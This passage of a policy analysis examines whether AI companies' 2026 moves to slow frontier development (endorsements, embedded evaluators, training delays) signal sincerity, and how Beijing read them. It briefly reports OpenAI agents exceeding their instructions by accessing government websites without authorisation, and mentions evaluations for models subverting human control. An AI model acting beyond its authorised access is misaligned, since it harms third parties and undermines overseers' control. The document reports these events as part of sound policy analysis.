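Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the heads of the four biggest American AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. At about 11 a.m. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI models, quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right." He had pointedly stayed out of the industry's earlier calls to slow down. At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct".

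Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their call would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or a manipulation timed for the election. Regulatory capture here means getting the government to write rules that suit a company and burden its competitors.

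Sacks was proposing a test of sincerity much like those in the signalling models. He thought an opportunist would call for rules that bound everyone but would not slow down before those rules took effect, so a company that slowed down alone would show that it was not one. Others shared his suspicion, including the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

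The executives also had reasons to speak other than to reassure one another. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause by law. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it disliked. Musk also had a commercial tie to Anthropic, a major customer of his data centres. The executives could therefore have endorsed the essay whether or not they were sincere.

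### What the endorsements committed anyone to

Musk and Hassabis promised nothing specific in their messages, but Altman said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. The Associated Press reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) that Altman believed OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. On that point he was closer to Sacks than to Amodei.

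Altman also told Fortune magazine that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He gave the interview on the Friday, before Amodei's essay appeared, so he was not replying to it, although the news came out on the same Saturday.

The postponement could still have been a costly signal, because a share sale raises money for chips. But it is hard to tell how much OpenAI gave up, since companies also postpone share sales when they expect a poor price, and OpenAI could hold the sale later. Anthropic did not reciprocate. It went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering.

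### How OpenAI matched the evaluators

The offer of access to evaluators is the best example of one company copying another's step. Altman promised within two and a half hours that OpenAI would match it, and the company announced its programme nine weeks later.

Anthropic also moved first in practice. On 18 September it announced a deal with the consulting firm Accenture, writing in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work with "employee-like access". Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

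OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether its models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and the company Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models.

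Several safety researchers thought this fell short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's team would have to tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approached it without prior approval. OpenAI replied that such programmes had no standards yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

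Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but reached the same verdict. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary pledges that companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise. The accord also makes it harder to credit Anthropic's example for the programme, because the signatories had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators and OpenAI would have had to do something like this anyway.

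Anthropic's version also has limits. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it.

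The same conflict makes governments resist arms inspections. A competitor deciding whether to trust Anthropic would most want to know its training plans and compute use, but Anthropic says it cannot publish information about compute or training. The competitor therefore has to trust METR's judgement without seeing the evidence.

Giving evaluators access does not slow a company down, which probably explains why OpenAI was willing to copy it. Access is valuable to a rival because it helps check other promises. Amodei called it the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

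He also offers a theory of why companies copy one another, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a competitor may match a safety measure to attract staff, without having concluded anything about Anthropic's intentions. It would be less likely to match a long pause, because that could drive away researchers who want to work on the best models.

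Amodei admits to a tension in this theory. Anthropic can pull others along more strongly when it leads, but leading also speeds up the field. Because the theory gives even a sincere company a reason to stay ahead, competitors cannot take Anthropic's efforts to lead as a sign that it is insincere. Its safety arguments don't prove that it is sincere either.

### OpenAI's second halt and Anthropic's delayed run

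OpenAI halted training again in the week of 21 September, after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation. As Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." On 28 September it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

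OpenAI's two halts are the clearest cases of a leading company stopping its most advanced training. But a company whose agents break into government websites could face lawsuits, new laws and angry customers, so it has good reasons to stop even if it cares only about winning. Nearly every opportunist would have paused too, so the halts should hardly change a competitor's estimate of OpenAI's sincerity.

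On 30 November, Amodei announced in the second part of his essay that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment. Anthropic kept selling its existing models.

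Because no accident forced Anthropic to stop, its delay could be better evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's halts. The delay also came after the election and the share sale, which counts against Sacks's suggestion that it was an election-season stunt. And part of the six-week delay had already passed when Anthropic announced it, so rivals had to take only the rest on trust.

It is harder to tell whether the delay was real. On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks refining them anyway. If so, it lost almost nothing by pausing. Another reader replied that an employee would expose such a public deception. A third thought Anthropic would not fake a pause until the race was nearly over, because doing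 so earlier would sacrifice trust for a minor gain.

The third reader's argument is reasonable, but it gives a competitor only limited reassurance, because a patient opportunist would also keep its early promises and cheat only when it mattered most. METR's staff could probably establish whether Anthropic had really planned to start in November, if the company let them publish the answer.

### How much six weeks is worth

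Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A complete six-week stop would use up almost half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest American competitor, and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months over China. Delaying only pretraining would use up less of the lead, because Anthropic could keep improving its methods and existing models in the meantime.

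The delay looks smaller beside the company's recent acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Associated Press, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, ABC News, 2026). A company that works at twice last year's speed but stops completely for six weeks still does as much in a year as it would have done in 92 weeks at the old speed. This calculation treats METR's estimate as more precise than it is, but a delay of this size clearly does not return Anthropic to its 2025 pace.

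Spending shows no restraint so far, but it is weak evidence. Anthropic's compute bill rose by about 75% in the third quarter of 2026, but most of that quarter came before Amodei's September essay. The company's long-term contracts would also keep the bill rising for some time even if it stopped training.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but the rise suggests that the company did not have to give up market value to make the promise. An opportunistic company that expected this reaction would have found the announcement attractive.

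Anthropic also promised that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones. The law that Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters comparison cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic's unilateral wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it wants the government to require of everyone.

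Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer close to worthless. After the September essay, he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude once AI began improving itself in earnest, so six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks.

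| Company | Step | Position in early December 2026 | Did it slow the company's frontier work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access for outside evaluators | METR started by 15 October and has published one assessment | No |
| OpenAI | Access for outside evaluators | Four organisations, with narrower access than Altman promised | No |
| OpenAI | No public share sale in 2026 | Made public on the day of Amodei's essay, in an interview given the day before. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale | Perhaps slightly, by delaying new money |
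| OpenAI | Halts in August and September | The first lasted two weeks, and the second had no fixed end | Yes, after safety failures |
| Anthropic | Delayed pretraining | Start moved from November to January at the earliest | Yes, if the original date was real |
| Anthropic | 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research | Announced on 30 November | Slightly, once it has a new model |
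| Google DeepMind and SpaceX | Endorsements of a slower pace | No specific promise in the messages of 12 September | No |

### Whether it was cheap talk

The endorsements of 12 September were what game theorists call cheap talk. None of the four executives named a speed, a date or a penalty, so each could carry on as before without breaking his word. Such talk can help companies that already want to slow down discover that others do too, but it gives a suspicious competitor no reason to change its mind.

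Anthropic can fairly answer its critics that it never offered to stop. Amodei wrote in September that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But a company that promises only to go more slowly, without saying how slowly, can describe almost any speed as restraint. The six weeks and the 14 days are short, but for the first time they gave outsiders something to check.

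Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This is the closest thing to its old promise to pause unilaterally. Again, only Anthropic decides whether the condition applies, and it has published no test that competitors could use to predict a halt.

The companies' other defence is that one developer's pause achieves little because the rest carry on. Anthropic has argued this since at least its February policy, and the employees who signed the July statement described the same pressure. This is a good argument about how fast AI will advance but a much weaker one about signalling, because a lone pause is informative precisely when competitors are free to exploit it. If Anthropic stopped for six months and let OpenAI move ahead, the world might be no safer, but it would be hard to accuse Anthropic of wanting only to win.

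The coordinated slowdown that Amodei prefers has the opposite strengths. He argues that companies could gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." That makes the slowdown easier for them to accept, and it might slow the whole field if auditors could verify it. But an opportunistic company that lost no ground to rivals would join too, so joining would be weak evidence of a company's character. A government outside the arrangement would have even less reason to be reassured, because Amodei limits the slowdown to what the American lead allows.

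By this standard, the companies had given one another very little evidence of sincerity by December. Anthropic has the best claim to have passed Sacks's test, though barely, because it kept its one firm promise from September and then delayed a training run without being forced to by an accident. OpenAI stopped more abruptly, but it did so under pressure from its own failures and delivered less access than Altman had promised. Competitors had had less than a week to respond to Anthropic's delay.

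Anthropic's decision in January will be more informative. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. If a competitor released a much stronger model over the new year and Anthropic still waited, it would be giving up far more than it did in November, and METR's staff would be on site to observe this.

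## How Beijing has read American talk of slowing down

The Chinese government is the most important audience for an American pause. In 2026 its ministries and newspapers twice responded to remarks by the head of Anthropic about slowing AI down. The United States had not paused AI development either time, so the responses show how Beijing reacted to a proposal and are only indirect evidence of how it would react to an actual pause.

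### From the 2023 letter to the summer of 2026

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. This would have restricted Chinese developers very little, because no Chinese company had a model that strong. Yi Zeng, a prominent AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the letter. Alibaba and SenseTime launched their own chatbots within three weeks, which its terms would have allowed. In late April the Politburo, the senior leadership of the Communist Party, called for developing general AI while guarding against its risks. The Politburo's published summary did not mention the letter.

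Three years later, five scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai cited the letter in criticising Anthropic. In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), they analyse the June essay in which Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow down. They point out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is not among the more than 30,000 people who signed the 2023 letter. They contrast this with his company's appeal in 2026, when investors valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic filed confidentially to go public on 1 June, published the essay on 4 June and released two stronger models on 9 June. It asked others to halt but, in the scholars' view, offered only a vague willingness to join them.

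Many of these criticisms came from Americans. The paper cites David Sacks, the former Trump administration official, who accused Anthropic of using talk of risk to suppress cheaper open-source competitors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had described Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". Such statements from an American company's domestic competitors can give Chinese scholars plenty of reasons to doubt it.

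The scholars' strongest argument concerns Anthropic's ties to the American state. Citing the Financial Times, they write that the company sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use a Claude model and design offensive cyber operations. They add that eight other technology companies agreed in May to put AI on the Defense Department's classified networks, where outsiders would find it even harder to check what a developer was doing.

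Their reading of one episode suggests that a costly act may not impress a sceptical observer. In February Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary labelled it a supply chain risk. Anthropic said this would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The scholars see the dispute as part of the company's effort to build its brand. They have a point, since neither term protects foreigners from American surveillance. But billions of dollars is a lot to give up for a brand, and an observer who dismisses that sacrifice might also dismiss the sales a company lost during a short pause.

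### The ministries and newspapers in September

Amodei published his September essay, which urged frontier companies to slow down, a few days after three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil Claude and GPT. President Xi Jinping was due to meet Trump in less than two weeks.

State media responded first. On 13 September, an editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and said it was "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

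Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded on Monday that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The commerce ministry was harsher. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), citing the Global Times, reports that the ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in ...". The same ministry had accused Washington of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry" when it rejected the distillation charges, so its officials may have regarded the essay and the charges as parts of one campaign. They also deal with American chip restrictions, which could explain why they were blunter than the diplomats.

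Beijing objected mainly to the source of the proposal and the terms attached to it. Neither ministry denied that AI is dangerous. ABC News also reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

The Global Times also interviewed researchers, who gave fuller reasons. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called the proposal groundless and hostile. He said Amodei accepted that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, but wanted to use chip restrictions to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. If those models are taking its customers, Anthropic would profit from a slowdown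 that also bound their developers, whether or not its safety concerns were sincere.

Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had said that the United States would lose its edge to China if it had a moratorium on AI development. By Wednesday, experts quoted in the paper were accusing both sides of the American debate, Johnson and Amodei, of wanting to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). One of them, the telecoms commentator Ma Jihua, predicted that "no company will actually slow down" and said that each wanted the others to. He was already partly wrong, because OpenAI had halted its frontier training for two weeks in August, although it did so after an accident.

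Qi does not quote any Chinese AI developer. This is a serious gap, because companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai would have to carry out any pause in China. The article does cite a JPMorgan analysis, which found that these companies' summer releases came close to the American frontier while being free to download and much cheaper to run. Companies catching up this quickly have commercial reasons to be suspicious when those ahead of them suggest that everyone slow down. Their engineers may still share some of their American counterparts' safety concerns.

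### Asking for restraint and chip controls together

Stan reports that in the same essay, Amodei urged the US government to block sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machinery to China. He also wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. These requests made his call to slow down less convincing as a sign of good intentions, because an American company that cared only about winning would also welcome a package that cut off its main foreign competitors' access to chips.

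Suppose Chinese officials think that 40 out of 100 American senders are sincere and 60 are opportunists. If all the sincere senders and 54 of the opportunists would propose a slowdown together with chip controls, hearing that proposal raises the officials' estimate of the chance that the sender is sincere from 40% to only 43%. If half of the sincere senders would leave out the chip controls, the same proposal lowers the estimate to 27%, so a proposal for restraint can make a rival more suspicious than before.

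But a sincere sender has good reason to want chip controls. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast but also fears a Chinese lead needs American companies to be far enough ahead to slow down without falling behind. Chip controls help preserve that lead. They may also make a joint pause easier to sustain. In Gan's model of such a pause, a follower with less compute takes longer to catch up, which gives the leader more time to detect cheating.

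This stability, however, puts China at a disadvantage. If both countries paused while the controls remained, China would be agreeing to stop while behind, with fewer chips to use when the pause ended. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could look like when the United States was also restricting China's access to compute. She said each government wants to prevent the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. American advocates of a pause need an answer to that question. They could offer to relax some of the controls once inspectors had verified a joint pause, although this would weaken one of the safeguards that might persuade Washington to join.

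### A company's proposal and a president's refusal

Stan notes that the commerce ministry responded to Amodei's personal essay as if the White House had written it. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher at the Shenzhen Institute, gave the Global Times one reason for this response. He argued that once people describe AI as a technology that will decide national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary technology company. Chinese military analysts had viewed Google DeepMind's AlphaGo similarly years earlier. The Fudan scholars' list of Anthropic's military and intelligence work makes this view easier to understand.

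But in September the American government clearly did not support the proposal. The day after the essay appeared, Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins." A Chinese official trying to judge whether the United States would hold back could reasonably give more weight to this refusal than to the proposal, because the president might have been able to commit the country and the company that made the proposal could not.

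The Global Times' experts resolved the contradiction by concluding that both men wanted to contain China. No American statement could count against this theory, because it explains both a call to slow down and a refusal to do so. Their reasoning is an extreme version of the motivated scepticism that psychologists find when people judge a rival's conciliatory signals.

An actual pause would be harder to explain this way. If leading American companies stopped training for six months while Chinese companies carried on, they would give up part of their lead, which is an unlikely way to contain a competitor. Chinese commentators might still say that the halt was fake or that the companies had run into technical trouble, but those are factual claims that evidence could at least partly settle. The September episode did not test the commentators' theory in this way.

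### The Washington summit and the November dialogue

The public quarrel did not prevent talks. On 24 September, ten days after reports of its attack on the essay, the commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. They would hold the next round in November, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

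The two sides published slightly different versions of the agreement, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. China's State Council called them an AI dialogue and said the exchange would take place in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. These differences are small, but a pause agreement would depend on much harder definitions, such as what counts as frontier training.

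An incident channel does not require anyone to slow down. On 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it should let either side promptly warn the other about a serious AI incident, and that the US-China AI dialogue was meant to reduce risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). If an American company restarted a training run during a pause for a harmless reason, Washington could use the channel to explain this before Beijing concluded that the pause was over. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

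On 16 November the United States announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of the technology. The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention guardrails. China kept talking even though the American government was now combining safety talks with chip controls, as Amodei's essay had done.

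The outcome of the November dialogue is unknown. On 24 November, Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri about what the two countries should discuss next, with a caption that still described the talks as scheduled for that month. The two sides may have met quietly or postponed the meeting. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

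### What Chinese sources say they want

The most specific Chinese statement of what would build confidence comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. In an article republished as Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it set out three aims for the November talks after speaking to people involved on both sides:

1. The two countries should agree on how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control.
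2. They should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what information to share. This must go beyond a verbal promise, with consequences for a side that fails to report.
3. China should take a full part in discussions of AI governance, and more countries should have a say.

In its second aim, the account also acknowledges the weakness of cheap talk. It calls for binding both governments on reporting but does not propose a penalty for training a forbidden model.

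None of these aims requires the United States to stop training. The foreign ministry's statements likewise stress wide participation and global rules, while the researchers in the Global Times complain about chips. A pause would therefore give Beijing something it has not publicly asked for. It could still be valuable, since governments often do not ask for concessions they think they cannot get. But if American companies stopped training while Washington tightened chip controls and negotiated mainly with its allies, Chinese officials would still have every grievance they have raised in public.

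The article is also more hopeful than the September commentaries. It reports that the prospects for cooperation were better than a few months earlier, and that both sides were willing to cooperate but had to work out how. It also reports a suggestion by Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, that California could try out cooperation first if the federal government moved slowly. A state could help develop shared safety standards, but it could not relax federal export controls or commit the country to a pause.

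### How Washington reads Chinese promises

American officials have similar doubts about China. Johnson argues against a moratorium on the assumption that Chinese developers would continue while Americans stopped. Amodei told CBS News in September that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

Americans have some reason for this distrust. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies reported fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. An American official who remembers this will probably see the distillation charges as part of a pattern.

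China's nuclear policy is a closer comparison to a reversible pause. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, a promise it could break within minutes. For decades it also kept a small arsenal and was widely thought to store most warheads apart from their missiles, which made the promise easier to believe. But American defence officials called the conditions of the pledge ambiguous, and the rapid growth of China's arsenal has made them more doubtful.

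Each government thus tends to judge the other's promises by the capabilities behind them. American officials look at China's missiles, and Chinese officials look at American chip policy. This is sensible, but it makes a pause less reassuring when the country that pauses keeps all of its capabilities.

### Amodei's December statement

On 6 December Amodei wrote on X that the American AI industry should not pause unilaterally. The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) reports that he would support a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He thought such a pause was very unlikely to happen and even less likely to last, but added that "we should try." A week earlier he had called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", so he now sounded more open to one that met these conditions.

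Anthropic's CEO thought a global slowdown was more realistic. In *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, he describes democracies adopting security and export measures that constrain China, while China limits its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party. He thought a global pause might give safety research another year or two, perhaps more.

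That estimate supports his case against pausing alone. With an American lead of about seven months, a unilateral pause that gave safety researchers that much time would probably erase the lead. Gorbachev's nuclear test moratorium also counts against pausing alone, because Washington never joined it.

Critics can reply that a short pause is also an option. With a seven-month lead, a three-month halt would leave the United States at least four months ahead. It would do little for safety research, but it would give Beijing an American sacrifice to evaluate, and the companies could announce the end date in advance. This is close to what Osgood recommended during the Cold War. The halt would be riskier if the true lead were only four months, or if rapid gains from AI-driven research made three months matter more than they used to.

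Another objection is that Amodei's condition gives neither country a reason to move first. Chinese leaders could announce that they would join a verifiable global pause if the United States did, and both sides could then keep training indefinitely. The offer would mean more if Amodei specified what verification Anthropic would accept from Chinese inspectors, or what it would do if Beijing agreed to open talks. He could also press Washington to make the offer, since a company cannot negotiate with China for the United States.

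His more realistic path may also undermine the global pause he says he would prefer. Chinese commentators cite export measures that constrain China as proof that Americans want to contain it. If he is right that the Party has its own reasons to fear powerful AI, Chinese leaders might already want mutual restraint. Their main obstacle would then be fear that the United States would exploit it, which tighter controls could easily make worse. If he is wrong and they would rather race, neither an American pause nor a gentler tone would persuade them to stop, and his case for the controls is stronger.

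Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning answered on 8 December that governments had to judge the right level of regulation and prevent AI from getting out of control. She called for "genuine multilateralism" and a global framework based on broad consensus. The News International does not quote her accepting or rejecting a pause, or commenting on the steps to slow down that Anthropic had announced a week earlier.

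Mao's reply was much milder than the ones in September, although Amodei had again recommended export measures. This suggests that chip controls were not the only reason for the earlier anger. Relations had warmed after two summits, and Amodei was now saying he would welcome a pause that included China. Mao may also have been answering only the part of his statement that reporters put to her. There are too few replies to tell which explanation is right.

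### What officials say and what they believe

In September, ministry spokesperson Guo was speaking to Chinese citizens, American negotiators preparing for the summit, and developing countries that Xi wanted to attract to a global AI framework. Accusing the United States of fearmongering could be useful with all three audiences, even if officials privately thought Amodei was sincere. Officials also had a bargaining reason to sound unimpressed, because admitting that an American proposal was serious would have led others to ask what China would do in return.

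The Global Times is an even less reliable guide to official thinking. It is a state-run paper with a nationalist outlook, and its reporters choose which experts to quote. The near-unanimity of those experts in September is therefore better evidence of the paper's editorial line than of the range of opinion among Chinese scholars. Its one quote from Tsinghua's Xiao Qian is too short to show what she thought of the whole proposal.

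The Fudan paper is better evidence that some of the scepticism is genuine. Its authors first published it on the Chinese social network WeChat, so it was not written only to influence foreigners, and they support their doubts with dates and documents. But they are academics at a state university writing on a politically sensitive subject, and the paper does not show how much they influence policy.

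Governments can be more or less interested in restraint than they say in public. Reagan's administration was more interested in Gorbachev's proposals than it admitted, and Soviet leaders were less committed to banning germ weapons than they pretended. Chinese officials' criticism could likewise hide their interest in restraint, or their calls for cooperation could exaggerate it.

China's commerce ministry reportedly accused the United States of seeking hegemony and then, within ten days, announced AI talks with it, so its public hostility was a poor guide to whether it would negotiate. The talks also covered tariffs and trade, from which China had much to gain, so agreeing to them does not show that it trusted Washington. Chinese negotiators' private requests would be clearer evidence. A government that took the possibility of an American pause seriously would want to know how it could verify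 one, and it would probably start working out how long its own companies could withstand a pause.
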